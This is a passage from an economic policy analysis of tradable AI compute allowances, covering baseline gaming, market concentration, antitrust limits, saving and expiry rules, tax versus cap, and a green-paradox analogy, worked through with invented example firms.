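F is also fixed in the model, whereas the formula ties a company's allocation to its output. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's two-year rolling average as one way to measure output. If this year's inference raises next year's allocation, the company has a reason to run more inference this year.

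### Inflated use and the baseline date

Under the scheme based on past use, if the regulator announces in June that next year's allowances will depend on this year's use, every extra unit that Birch uses before New Year will bring it about 0.75 of an allowance, worth $4.5m. Birch therefore gains by running any unit that loses less than $4.5m. If the same baseline determines five years of allocations, the reward is $22.5m per unit, ignoring interest, and Birch might run its chips on nearly useless work.

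Alder has the same incentive. Suppose both raise their use by 20%, to 144 and 96 units. The cap is still 150, so γ falls from 0.75 to 0.625, and they receive 90 and 60 allowances, as before. Their 40 units of extra computing have earned them no additional allowances, and the scheme has sped up AI for six months when it was meant to slow it.

A benchmark shifts companies' incentive toward inflating their output. If output is measured by sales, they need customers who want the product, although they could attract more by cutting prices or giving it away. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme measures output in FLOP, which a company could inflate with only idle chips and electricity.

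Basing free allowances on a rolling average spreads out the reward for producing more but doesn't remove it. The EU adjusts a plant's free allocation when its two-year average production rises or falls by 15%, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. A company with steady production would have to produce 30% more for one year to reach that threshold, and a company that expected its average to rise by 14% would have a strong reason to produce a little more. The Commission has adopted rules against manipulation, but they would be harder to enforce for AI because unneeded computation doesn't leave a stockpile as evidence, as unwanted steel does.

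Updating the baseline may do little harm once a cap is in force. In *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, Lange and Böhringer (2003) studied a two-period model of a closed system, where the companies' own trading sets the price. They found that the best rule gives out later allowances in proportion to earlier emissions, plus an amount that no company can influence. For example, if using an allowance this year brings a company $4.5m of allowances next year, companies will pay $10.5m for one this year instead of $6m, and the higher price cancels the reward for using it. Total use can't rise because the cap still binds.

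The result doesn't apply to allocation by past output, which the closed-system rule excludes, or to a small scheme whose price is set elsewhere, such as one linked to a much larger foreign market. In such a scheme, later allocations should ideally ignore companies' earlier decisions. *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering*, a Statistics Norway paper, also considers companies that enter or leave the market and finds that updating works much like a fixed baseline.

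But nothing limits total computing use before the first cap takes effect, so an early baseline date matters most then. If the regulator announces in December 2026 that allocations will depend on use in 2025, extra computing in December earns no extra allowances. Companies may still try to guess the date before the announcement. If Birch thinks there is a one in five chance that this year's use will count, an extra unit is worth $0.9m to it for each year of allocation, compared with $4.5m if it were certain. Birch may also suspect that the regulator will update the baseline later.

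An early baseline date soon becomes unfair to companies that have grown. A company that doubled its compute every six months would use 16 times as much after two years, but would receive allowances for the old amount. Regulators then come under pressure to adjust the baseline. For allocations in 2027–2030, the UK government is letting operators in its carbon market leave 2020, or both 2020 and 2021, out of their baselines. That is reasonable after a pandemic, but each operator will presumably pick the option that gives it the most allowances.

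An auction avoids the problem because it needs no baseline. If companies wouldn't accept an auction immediately, the regulator could use an early baseline for the first year or two and auction a growing share of the allowances after that.

### A market with few large buyers

Trading works best when no company can affect the price much. The chip market already falls far short of this. Large cloud companies and frontier laboratories make deals worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, on terms that thousands of smaller firms can't get, according to Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil*. An allowance market would probably have the same large buyers.

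A company might buy allowances to keep a competitor from using them. Suppose Birch needs 50 allowances to train a model that would compete with Alder's, and they are worth $6m each to Birch, $300m in total. If the new model would cost Alder $400m in lost profit, Alder can pay slightly more than $300m for the allowances, leave them unused, and still be almost $100m better off. This works only if Birch can't easily buy 50 more from someone else. Alder would then have less competition, and if it could save the allowances, it might later use them all at once. A regulator that cared only about reducing computing might not mind the purchase while the allowances go unused.

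The usual remedy is a holding limit. If no company could hold more than 40% of the 150 allowances, Alder would have to sell 30 of the 90 it received free. The limit would also prevent any company from putting more than 60 units into a single run, which may be useful for safety. But a strict limit would prevent useful trade. If four companies held equal shares and the limit were 25%, none of them could buy more allowances.

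The regulator would also have to decide which companies to count together. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. If Microsoft and OpenAI had separate limits, Microsoft could profit by holding allowances that OpenAI's competitors needed.

To help companies like Cedar, the regulator could reserve 15 of the allowances for new entrants. Alder might then pay a small company to apply for them and pass them on. A two-year resale ban would stop this, but Cedar's allowances would sit unused if its plans failed. The regulator could offer to buy them back at the price Cedar paid.

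Purchases can also reveal a company's plans. If Alder buys 40 of the market's 150 allowances in March, Birch will probably guess that a large run is coming and may be able to estimate its size. Birch might then start its own run sooner to avoid falling behind. And if sellers know that Alder needs a few more allowances to finish, they can charge it a high price. Sealed bids and an exchange that hides buyers' names would help. These measures would also make hoarding harder for competitors to spot, so the regulator would need to see every company's holdings.

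### Would allowances protect the largest companies?

Critics of this year's pacing proposals have mostly attacked an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies coordinate on safety, rather than tradable allowances. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation with such an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worry that an exemption would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

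The criticism applies at least as well to free allowances based on past use. Alder would receive $540m of them because it was already large, while Cedar would have to buy allowances from its competitors. Even with an auction, a cap makes growth harder for entrants. Without a cap, Cedar could buy newly made chips and expand without any other company shrinking. Under a fixed cap, every allowance Cedar gets is one that another company goes without. Christoph's multiplier might make this worse if evaluators gave cautious ratings to companies with no record.

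Bornstein and Bedi reply that small, efficient companies would gain by selling their surplus allowances. Birch, for example, has ten to sell, but an equally efficient company with a hundredth of its output would have only a tenth of an allowance. Large companies may also be more efficient per FLOP, because they can afford the newest chips. Selling allowances would help a small company pay its bills but would do little to help it catch up.

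A better option would be to exempt small users entirely and auction allowances to the rest. The frontier is already hard to enter. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that competing with the leaders takes tens of billions of dollars in chips alone. An auction would add to that cost, even with some allowances set aside for entrants, but incumbents would have to pay too.

### Why companies can't simply set up the market themselves

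Suppose Alder and Birch, without waiting for a law, agree to use no more than 100 units between them, take 50 each, and trade. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal in themselves ("per se"), including price fixing, bid rigging and agreements to limit output.

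The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. Amodei's suggested forms of coordination include limits on training compute, and he acknowledges that some coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. Tradable limits might be even harder to defend in court, because in every sale one competitor would pay another to compute less.

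A safety motive may not protect laboratories from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but notes that a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. He sees little risk if each laboratory decides to pause on its own. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend than a formal agreement between laboratories. The commitments, checks and penalties that make an agreement effective are also good evidence that the agreement exists.

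Some antitrust lawyers are more optimistic. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition. He would defend them under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits restrictions that support a legitimate collaboration. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of experts mostly opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One panellist doubted that the law allows safety benefits to offset a loss of competition.

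The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. New guidance could reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. A proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about threats such as loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. As described there, the proposal wouldn't cover an agreement to divide up compute.

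A government-run market largely avoids the antitrust problem. Felstead argues that if a statute required developers to stop at certain thresholds, obeying it would not be a conspiracy, and the same reasoning should apply to a compulsory cap. The regulator would set the total and distribute the allowances, and each company would decide for itself how many to buy. Antitrust law would still apply to the companies' conduct in the market. If Alder and Birch agreed to bid low at the auction, or to sell nothing to Cedar, the statute would not protect them.

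## Saving, borrowing and expiry

The scheme's timing rules determine whether Birch can use its 20 spare allowances after New Year. With banking, an allowance stays valid until its holder uses it. With borrowing, a company may use next year's allowances now and have fewer later. Many schemes mark each allowance with the first year it can be used, and some add an expiry date. For now, we assume that companies know these rules and don't fear that the regulator will revoke anything.

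Even schemes that forbid borrowing permit some of it in practice, because companies surrender allowances at most once a year, and in some schemes once in three years, and can hold too few in between. An AI developer could do a whole year's training in February and start looking for allowances in November. *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits* (Hasegawa and Salant, 2015) reviews two decades of research and finds that most of it overlooks this kind of borrowing.

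### Why the price rises at the interest rate

Suppose an allowance costs $6m, the interest rate is 10%, and everyone expects a price of $8m next year. A trader can borrow $6m, buy an allowance, keep it for a year, sell it for $8m and repay $6.6m. Other traders will do the same. Their buying raises this year's price, and the allowances they save lower next year's. The profit disappears when

P(t+1) = (1 + r) × P(t),

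where P(t) is the price in year t and r is the interest rate. If companies expected a smaller rise, they would sell spare allowances now and earn interest on the money, so nobody would save.

*A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing* (Rubin 1996) derives how the allowance price changes over time in a market that runs continuously for a fixed number of years. The price rises at the interest rate throughout if companies may both save and borrow allowances, but more slowly when they want to borrow and can't. Economists call a price rise at the interest rate Hotelling's rule, after a 1931 result about exhaustible resources. A fixed stock of allowances is also exhaustible, since each one used leaves fewer for later.

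Suppose that companies together want to use Q units each year when the price in millions of dollars is 16 − 0.1Q. The cap is 100 units this year and 52 next year. If companies save s units, the price is 6 + 0.1s this year and 10.8 − 0.1s next year. They would save 20 units, the amount that makes next year's price 1.1 times this year's.

| | Use this year | Price this year | Use next year | Price next year |
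|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 100 | $6m | 52 | $10.8m |
| Free saving | 80 | $8m | 72 | $8.8m |

Total use is 152 units either way. The companies give up 20 units worth $7m each on average and gain 20 worth $9.8m each a year later, which leaves them about $38m better off after interest. If the regulator issued the same allowances in the opposite order, 52 and then 100, companies that could borrow freely would borrow 28 and again use 80 and 72. The dates on the allowances affect the timing of use only when the rules restrict saving or borrowing.

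Real prices don't follow the rule exactly. Holders want extra return for the risk that the price will fall. But they may accept a lower return on a small reserve because it protects them against running short. That protection would be valuable to a developer in the middle of a long training run.

Unrestricted saving keeps companies' costs down but doesn't necessarily minimise harm. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, found that companies free to move emissions between years often emit too much early on. In their simplest case, harm depends on each year's emissions, and costs and harms don't change over time, so it would be best to emit the same amount every year, 76 units in the example. Because of interest, companies instead emit 80 units in the first year and 72 in the second.

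Their remedy is to pay interest in allowances. If each saved allowance becomes m allowances next year, the condition changes to m × P(t+1) = (1 + r) × P(t). When m equals 1 + r, the price stays level and companies no longer have a reason to favour early use. Borrowers would owe interest at the same rate.

### What happens when allowances expire

If this year's allowances expire at New Year, the prices in the example go back to $6m and $10.8m. Traders can't profit from the gap, because an allowance bought this year can't be used next year.

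On the last day there will almost certainly be either too many allowances or too few. If there are too many, even by a small number, holders of the spare ones will accept almost anything for them and the price falls to about zero. If there are too few, companies will pay up to the cost of breaking the rules. Before the last day, therefore,

price ≈ chance of a shortage × cost of being short.

Alberola and Chevallier (2007), in *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions*, used a version of this formula, due to Ellerman and Parsons, to estimate the chance of a shortage in the EU carbon market's first phase. They took the cost of being short as a €40 penalty plus the price of a second-phase allowance. If that allowance costs €20, being short costs €60. A first-phase price of €15 then implies a 25% chance of a shortage, and a price of €0.60 implies a 1% chance.

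Expiry also gives Birch a reason to use its 20 leftover allowances on anything worth more than the cost of the chips and electricity, such as producing training data to keep for a run in March.

### Two markets that restricted saving

The EU market's first phase ran from 2005 to 2007. Companies could save and borrow allowances within it but couldn't carry them into the second phase, which began in 2008. France and Poland had meant to allow this, but both gave way, and the European Commission confirmed the ban in March 2007. Governments had a fairly good reason for the ban, because the Kyoto Protocol limited their countries' total emissions from 2008, so any allowances that factories carried over would have forced larger cuts on the rest of the economy.

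The allowance price was €8 on 1 January 2005 and later reached €25–30. In late April 2006, governments published the first year's emissions, which were about 80 million tonnes, or 4%, below the number of allowances issued. The price fell as a result, with more than half of the drop coming within four days. By May 2007 it was falling towards zero, while the price of allowances for the second phase had risen to around €20.

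First-phase and second-phase allowances each covered a tonne of carbon dioxide, but only second-phase allowances were valid after 2007. If companies could have carried over the surplus, a first-phase allowance would have been worth nearly as much as a second-phase one, although the extra supply would have lowered the price of both. The surplus alone therefore can't explain a price near zero. Alberola and Chevallier also found statistical evidence that official announcements about the French ban contributed to the low price, and the published version (Alberola and Chevallier, 2009) adds the Polish ban. I find the price gap more convincing, because the announcements came while traders were still reacting to news of the surplus.

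The collapse also hurt companies that had planned ahead. Ifri, a French research institute, notes that electricity producers had to factor in carbon costs of up to €30 a tonne during the first 18 months. A company that spent €25 a tonne on cutting emissions in early 2006, to free allowances for 2007, would have saved money by waiting and buying the allowances instead.

In RECLAIM, the emissions market for nitrogen and sulphur oxides in greater Los Angeles, allowances were valid for one year, in two overlapping cycles. Companies could therefore shift their use of allowances by some months but couldn't build up savings over several years. In 2000, during California's electricity crisis, gas-fired power stations ran much more than usual and needed more allowances. The average price of nitrogen oxide allowances rose from roughly $4,000 a ton to more than $40,000. Companies had held surplus allowances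 in most of the earlier years, but those had expired.

Saved allowances would have softened the shock, but demand for electricity was so unusual that nobody can say by how much. RECLAIM is therefore weaker evidence about expiry than the EU's first phase, where two otherwise similar allowances traded side by side. A compute market could easily have a similar shock if a discovery suddenly made large training runs more valuable.

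### Better algorithms and the race to be first

A saved compute allowance differs from a saved carbon allowance because it will achieve more next year. Suppose Birch wants to train a model that needs 90 units with today's methods and would bring in $900m. A common estimate for language models is that the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold a year, so next year the model would need 30 units. Allowances cost $6m now and $6.6m next year. Ignoring chips and electricity, the choice is:

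- Train now: $900m − $540m = $360m.
- Train next year: $900m − $198m = $702m, which is worth $638m today.

Birch should wait unless the delay would cost it more than $306m in revenue, about a third of the total. It could either save its allowances or sell them now and buy 30 next year, which costs the same after interest.

Suppose Alder is planning the same model. The company that finishes first earns $900m and the other earns $200m. If they finish together, each earns $550m. The table shows Birch's profit in today's money, assuming that both companies can buy all the allowances they want at the prices above.

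| | Alder trains now | Alder waits |
|---|---|---|
| Birch trains now | $10m | $360m |
| Birch waits | $2m | $320m |

Birch does better by training now whatever Alder does. Alder is in the same position, so they both train now and make $10m each, although they could have made $320m each by waiting. In reality, their bids would probably push up the price of allowances and wipe out even the $10m.

These payoffs are invented, and the result depends on them. The high estimate, based on inference prices, is that the compute needed falls 28-fold in a year. At that rate, the model would need only about three units next year and both companies would wait. But waiting can't save Birch more than the $540m it would spend on allowances today, so if being first were worth billions, it would not wait at any rate of progress.

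Borrowing would make the race worse. Without it, the two companies can use only this year's allowances plus any savings. If Alder could borrow, it could train one enormous model on several years' allowances. It might then go bankrupt or persuade the regulator to forgive the debt, and the model would still exist. Alberola and Chevallier mention a similar worry in Europe, where companies' debts might have grown so large that governments had to consider them when negotiating the next cap.

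### The danger of unused compute

As algorithms improve, saving allowances can also increase their total effect. Suppose companies use 80 of 100 allowances a year for four years and then use the 80 they have saved. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, those 80 allowances would do as much in the fifth year as 6,480 could have done in the first. If the companies had instead used 20 more allowances in each of the first four years, the extra computing would have been worth only 800 first-year allowances. The companies would have stayed within the cap on FLOP throughout, but the jump in capability in the fifth year might be what the regulator wanted to prevent.

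If the scheme collapses, unused allowances no longer matter, but the chips remain. AI Futures Project worries that these chips could then enable a sudden burst of AI progress, and Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quantifies this risk. Under Plan A, the world's stock of compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway self-improvement about five times faster. At that rate, a process that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

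Unused algorithms would also accumulate. Plan A lets companies publish new methods but forbids them to use those judged too dangerous, so a government that broke the agreement could apply all the forbidden methods at once. Knowing this, each government might be tempted to break the agreement first.

Plan A would deter cheating by putting each country's data centres where its rival could destroy them. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. The cheater could destroy the rival's chips in return, and might already have copied its best models elsewhere. An alternative is to stop building chips and let capabilities grow slowly through better software, but this would leave less compute for some safer designs, such as large models that reason in readable text. Forethought leans towards starting with the limit on chips, because a government that changed its mind could add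 chips more easily than it could destroy them.

However, ten years of safety research might make even a very fast burst of progress after a breakdown less dangerous than a slower one today. Forethought accepts that the added danger would seem small to someone who already expects catastrophe without an agreement. It would seem much larger to someone who thinks a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent runaway progress.

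An expiry date on allowances would not limit the stock of chips, and might encourage companies to build more so that they could use every allowance in time. A limit on chip numbers deals directly with the danger of a growing stock. Limits on saving allowances are useful mainly for preventing a burst of computing while the scheme is still working.

### Comparing limits on saving

Hasegawa and Salant reproduce a comparison of nine schemes whose rules on timing differ a good deal. The table shows some of these rules and how each might affect compute.

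| Rule | Where | Likely effect on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited saving | Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, in the north-eastern US | Companies can wait for better algorithms and build up large savings |
| Expiry at the end of a phase | EU, 2005–2007 | A rush before the deadline if there is a surplus |
| Short, overlapping validity | RECLAIM | Companies can move runs by a few months, but shortages cause high prices |
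| A charge, in allowances, on using savings above a threshold | NOx Budget Program, in the eastern US | Small reserves keep their value and large ones lose some |
| Borrowing with interest | Waxman–Markey climate bill, which never became law | Racing companies can still borrow, at a cost |

Saving may also encourage rule-breaking. In laboratory experiments by Cason and Gangadharan, which Alberola and Chevallier cite, participants who could save allowances broke the rules more often when enforcement was weak, and total emissions rose. The same could well happen with compute allowances, since a regulator might struggle to find hidden training runs.

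I think the best option for compute would be to shrink saved allowances in line with algorithmic progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, 90 allowances saved this year would become 30 next year, which is enough to train the same model. Birch could wait for its data without losing capability, and its savings wouldn't become much more dangerous. In Kling and Rubin's formula, m would be one-third. With interest at 10%, the allowance price would have to rise 3.3-fold in a year before anyone saved just to resell.

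The regulator would have to estimate the rate of progress, though, and a mistake would bring back the incentive to rush or to wait. Leiby and Rubin (2001) faced a similar difficulty in *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions*, because their ideal exchange rate between years depends on how the harm from another tonne of emissions changes over time. They admit that a regulator without that information may do better to issue the right number of allowances each year and forbid both saving and borrowing.

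Whether allowances should be savable also depends on whether the harm accumulates. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* suggests allowing companies to save allowances for pollutants that build up over time. Training resembles these pollutants in one way, because a trained model continues to exist. Allowances for running copies should probably not be savable, since a company could save enough of them to run a huge number of copies at once.

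A regulator can also control when it hands out allowances. Hasegawa and Salant explain that handing them out gradually doesn't change when companies use them, provided that by any date companies have received at least as many as they would have chosen to use by then. Issuing allowances quarterly might therefore not affect ordinary plans, while making it harder for a company to use a whole year's allowances in January.

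### Would a tax be better than a cap?

A government could tax compute instead of capping it. If it knew exactly what compute was worth to companies, a tax and a cap could have the same effect. In the first year of the example, a tax of $6m a unit leads companies to use 100 units, and a cap of 100 units leads to a price of $6m a unit.

They differ when the government is wrong. Suppose each unit turns out to be worth $3m more than it expected. Under the tax, companies use 130 units. Under the cap they still use 100 and the price rises to $9m. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which mistake is worse. The advantage of a tax over a cap is approximately

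Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²).

For compute, σ² measures the government's uncertainty about what another unit is worth to companies, and C″ is how quickly that value falls as they use more. B″ is negative, and its size is how quickly the harm from each extra unit rises. A positive Δ favours the tax. Δ is negative, and the cap is better, when the harm from each extra unit rises faster than its value falls.

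In the example, C″ is 0.1. If the error is equally likely to be $3m in either direction, σ² is 9. Suppose the hundredth unit does $6m of harm and each further unit does $0.3m more harm than the last. Then Δ is 9 × (−0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 0.02 = −90, so the cap is better by $90m on average. If each further unit does only $0.02m more harm than the last, the tax is better by $36m on average.

Climate change is closer to the second case, because one year's emissions add little to the stock already in the air. Hasegawa and Salant report a simulation by Pizer in which the best carbon tax produced five times the gain of the best fixed cap. Compute might be closer to the first case if there is a point at which a slightly larger run produces a model that can improve itself without help. Weitzman thought limits on quantity were generally better for avoiding disastrous mistakes. But nobody knows how much compute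 a run would need to produce such a model.

Weitzman gives another reason that seems to favour a cap on compute over a tax. Uncertainty about harm doesn't normally affect the choice between them, but it does if the harm is greatest when using less compute costs companies the most. A better algorithm, for example, could make a unit of compute both more profitable and more dangerous. Under a fixed tax, companies would then use more compute just as it became more dangerous.

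His analysis assumes that the government sets the tax or cap and then keeps it fixed for a while. Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (2019), studied what happens when the government learns and adjusts its policy. If companies can save allowances, today's price depends on what they expect the government to do next. In the earlier example, companies that foresee a cap of 52 save 20 allowances and use only 80 units this year, before the government has acted. A tax of $6m gives them no such reason to use less this year.

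Pizer and Prest found that savable allowances can therefore achieve the best possible result if the government makes the right policy changes and companies predict them correctly. A tax can't, because it doesn't link one year to the next. Under more realistic assumptions, where companies predict badly or the government chooses badly, the case for a tax is stronger. Suppose companies save 20 allowances because they expect the cut to 52, but the government leaves the cap at 100. They then have 120 to use next year, the price falls to $4m, and compute use rises from 80 units to 120, a 50% increase that the government didn't intend.

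## Why an expected cut changes when allowances are used

In the last example, companies saved 20 allowances because they expected a smaller cap next year, which would make each saved allowance more valuable. Birch wanted to use its allowances at once because it feared that the regulator would cancel any unused ones at New Year, making them worthless.

### A model with two periods

Suppose Birch has Q allowances to use over this year and next. The q-th unit of compute it uses in either year is worth a − bq, so it does its most valuable computing first. With probability p, the regulator revokes whatever Birch has left at New Year and pays it c per allowance. Birch uses q1 this year and, if it keeps its allowances, q2 = Q − q1 next year. Ignoring interest, it should go on using allowances this year until

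a − b·q1 = (1 − p)(a − b·q2) + p·c.

The left side is the value of one more unit of computing this year. The right side is what Birch can expect from keeping the allowance, which is either another unit next year or the payment. We assume for now that the government pays nothing, so c is zero.

If a = 100, b = 1 and Q = 100, with money measured in hundreds of thousands of dollars, the first unit is worth almost $10m and the fiftieth is worth $5m. The condition then simplifies to q1 = 100 ÷ (2 − p).

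| Chance of revocation | Use this year | Left at New Year | Average total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 25% | 57 | 43 | 89 |
| 50% | 67 | 33 | 83 |
| 75% | 80 | 20 | 85 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A revocation achieves little if Birch sees it coming. When Birch is certain of it, Birch still uses all 100 units, but a year early, whereas a complete surprise would have stopped 50 from being used. If Birch puts the chance at 50%, it moves 17 units from next year to this one, even if the regulator then does nothing.

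The example is slightly favorable to Birch, because Birch has just enough useful work for 100 units in one year. If it had 150 allowances, it would have no worthwhile use for the last 50 that year, and it would lose them if revocation were certain.

Birch could try to sell instead of hurrying. If the regulator threatens only Birch, then Alder will buy the allowances and has no reason to rush. If the threat covers everyone's savings, a buyer faces the same risk and pays less. With many companies like Birch and a 50% chance of revocation, the price falls from $5m to $3.3m this year, then jumps to $6.7m next year if the allowances survive. Including interest, the earlier rule for prices becomes

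P(t+1) = (1 + r) × P(t) ÷ (1 − p),

where P(t+1) is the price if the regulator revokes nothing. With interest at 10% and a 20% chance of revocation, holders need to expect a rise of 37.5% before they will save.

A firm's chips also limit how much of its allowance it can use before an expected cut. Suppose Birch's chips can do only 60 units a year. Birch reaches that limit once the chance of revocation passes one-third. Even if revocation were certain, it could use only 60 units and would lose the other 40.

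If its chips are already busy, Birch can rush only by moving them from other work. Suppose it uses 50 units for training and 10 for customer work. The customer work needs no allowances and is worth $4.5m a unit in either year. Using an allowance now therefore gains Birch only the difference in value between the training and the customer work it displaces. Birch raises its training to just 52 units when the chance of revocation is 50%, and to 55 when revocation is certain. The companies most likely to rush are therefore those with idle chips, low-value work to drop, or a quick way to rent more chips.

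### Which cuts reward haste and which reward saving

Now suppose Birch receives 60 allowances this year, expects 60 more next year, and plans to use 60 each year. If it learns that next year's allocation will fall to 20, and saved allowances stay valid, it saves 20 and uses 40 in both years. The smaller cap therefore reduces computing before it takes effect. If Birch can't save allowances, it uses 60 this year and 20 next year, so the announcement doesn't change how much it computes this year.

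A regulator could instead keep the number of allowances the same and make each cover fewer FLOP. If Birch has 100 allowances and each will cover only half a unit from New Year, it uses 60 this year and saves 40, which will cover 20 units. Under a 50% chance of revocation it would use 67 this year, although a saved allowance loses half its coverage on average in both cases. Birch uses fewer here because it knows it will be short of compute next year, which makes each unit it saves more valuable. If new allowances shrink too, the reasons to use allowances early and to save them can nearly cancel. If Birch had 60 allowances now and 60 more to come, and all of them covered a fifth less from New Year, it would save about one.

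A rule that takes away unused allowances can cause a rush to use them, even when nobody wants to reduce computing. A regulator might adopt such a rule to stop hoarding. Suppose Birch has 100 allowances and may keep its remaining balance only if it has used at least 80% of them by New Year. It then uses 80 instead of the 50 it would otherwise have used. It would even run worthless jobs to reach 80, provided they cost less than the remaining 20 allowances are worth.

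A published cancellation rule can encourage companies to use allowances sooner or to save them. If the rule cancels any savings above 30 allowances per company, Birch uses 70 and saves 30. If the regulator instead holds back new allowances whenever companies' total savings are large, Birch's savings stay valid while allowances become scarcer, which encourages it to save.

| Expected change | Birch's position | Use this year, without and with the change | Rewards |
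|---|---|---|---|
| Certain revocation of savings | 100 in hand | 50 → 100 | Haste |
| Half as many FLOP per allowance | 100 in hand | 50 → 60 | Haste, but less of it |
| Loss of savings if use is under 80% | 100 in hand | 50 → 80 | Haste and wasted computing |
| Cancellation of savings above 30 | 100 in hand | 50 → 70 | Haste |
| Next year's allocation cut to 20 | 60 in hand, 60 due | 60 → 40 | Saving |

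A company that has to buy allowances has a reason to wait if it expects the cap to rise. If the cap will rise from 100 to 120 units, the price in the earlier market example falls from $6m to $4m, so a company that needs 90 allowances saves $180m by starting a year later. Total use this year may still reach the cap, because nobody gains by keeping an allowance that will soon be cheaper, but urgent projects replace those that can wait. If the regulator instead plans to double what each allowance covers, a company that already holds allowances also has a reason to wait, because a 90-unit run would need 90 allowances now but 45 next year.

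### The green paradox

Economists worked out much of this for oil. Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, asked what owners of fossil fuels would do if they expected climate policy to become stricter. By Hotelling's rule, with extraction costs included, an owner is indifferent between pumping a barrel now and pumping it next year when

i = yearly price rise ÷ (price − extraction cost),

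where i is the interest rate. If the owner also fears that a rival will seize the field, with probability π in each year, the left side becomes i + π. With interest at 5% and a 5% risk, the price rise has to equal 10% of the profit on a barrel. Until it does, owners pump more now. This is Birch's problem in continuous time, with a coup in place of a revocation.

A carbon tax can have the same effect if it takes a rising share of owners' profits, because this encourages them to sell early. A constant tax on profits takes the same share whenever they sell, so it doesn't alter their timing. Subsidies for solar power or home insulation also bring sales forward if owners expect them to reduce future demand enough. Sinn called the result the green paradox, because a policy meant to slow global warming speeds it up. Extraction costs weaken the effect, but they were only about 15% of the oil price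 in 2006.

Extracting more fuel now isn't necessarily worse overall. In *Global Warming and the Green Paradox*, Van der Ploeg and Withagen (2015) use "weak" for cases where an announced tax makes owners extract faster. They argue that the tax may also leave more fuel in the ground for good, which can offset the harm. The working-paper version, *Global warming and the green paradox*, reserves "strong" for cases where total environmental damage rises.

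The evidence on expropriation is also mixed. Sinn cites a 2000 study by Bohn and Deacon, which found that political risk may slow oil extraction because companies invest less in exploration and equipment, but that frequent coups tended to speed it up. Something similar seems likely for compute. A developer that fears losing its allowances in three years has less reason to build data centres, so it will have fewer chips to use before then. A developer that fears losing them in three months will probably use the chips it already has.

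### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Sinn's paradox comes from policies that leave fuel owners free to choose how much to extract each year. He thought a worldwide cap on emissions could avoid it, since governments would then fix the total. The Kyoto Protocol didn't fix a worldwide total, because the countries with binding limits used only 29% of the world's carbon supply. A compute cap also fixes a total, so companies can't use more in a year than that year's allowances, plus any they have saved or the rules let them borrow. They can still rush to use compute before the cap begins, by using saved allowances, or in countries outside the cap.

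Computing capacity also differs from oil in that it isn't a fixed stock. Oil left underground is still there next year, whereas idle chip time can't be saved, but there will be more chips next year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI laboratory whose compute doubles every six months. If the laboratory postpones all its research for a year, its compute quadruples, so it can then follow its original path using an eighth of its compute instead of half.

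If the laboratory keeps using half, it makes up much of the delay. Gan assumes, for illustration, that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Under Gan's equations, development that would have taken 18 months then takes about 23, including the year's pause, so the pause adds about five months instead of twelve. A company expecting a temporary pause therefore has less reason to rush than an oil owner expecting to lose a field. This holds only if the company can buy chips during the pause and use them freely afterwards. A permanent cap would remove most of the benefit.

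Progress gives a developer another reason to start late. A very long training run can achieve less than a shorter one that begins later with better chips, better methods and more money. If these advantages together grow at a continuous rate g, what a run of length T achieves by a given end date is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses yearly growth of 1.37 times in computing per dollar, 3 times in the efficiency of algorithms and 3.5 times in spending on frontier training. The best length is then about 4.5 months, or about 8.5 months without the growth in spending.

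A company that learned in January of a cut due the following January might not start training at once. It could spend the spring and summer collecting chips and data, then begin its last run in mid-August. A year's notice could produce a bigger rush before the cut than three months' notice.

A cap might weaken this reason to wait if it also slowed the discovery of better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tests this in a preliminary way by counting how many past techniques developers could have discovered under various limits on compute. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though strict ones may slow it somewhat. Unlike oil in the ground, saved allowances would therefore probably keep gaining in power.

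### When the cap adjusts itself

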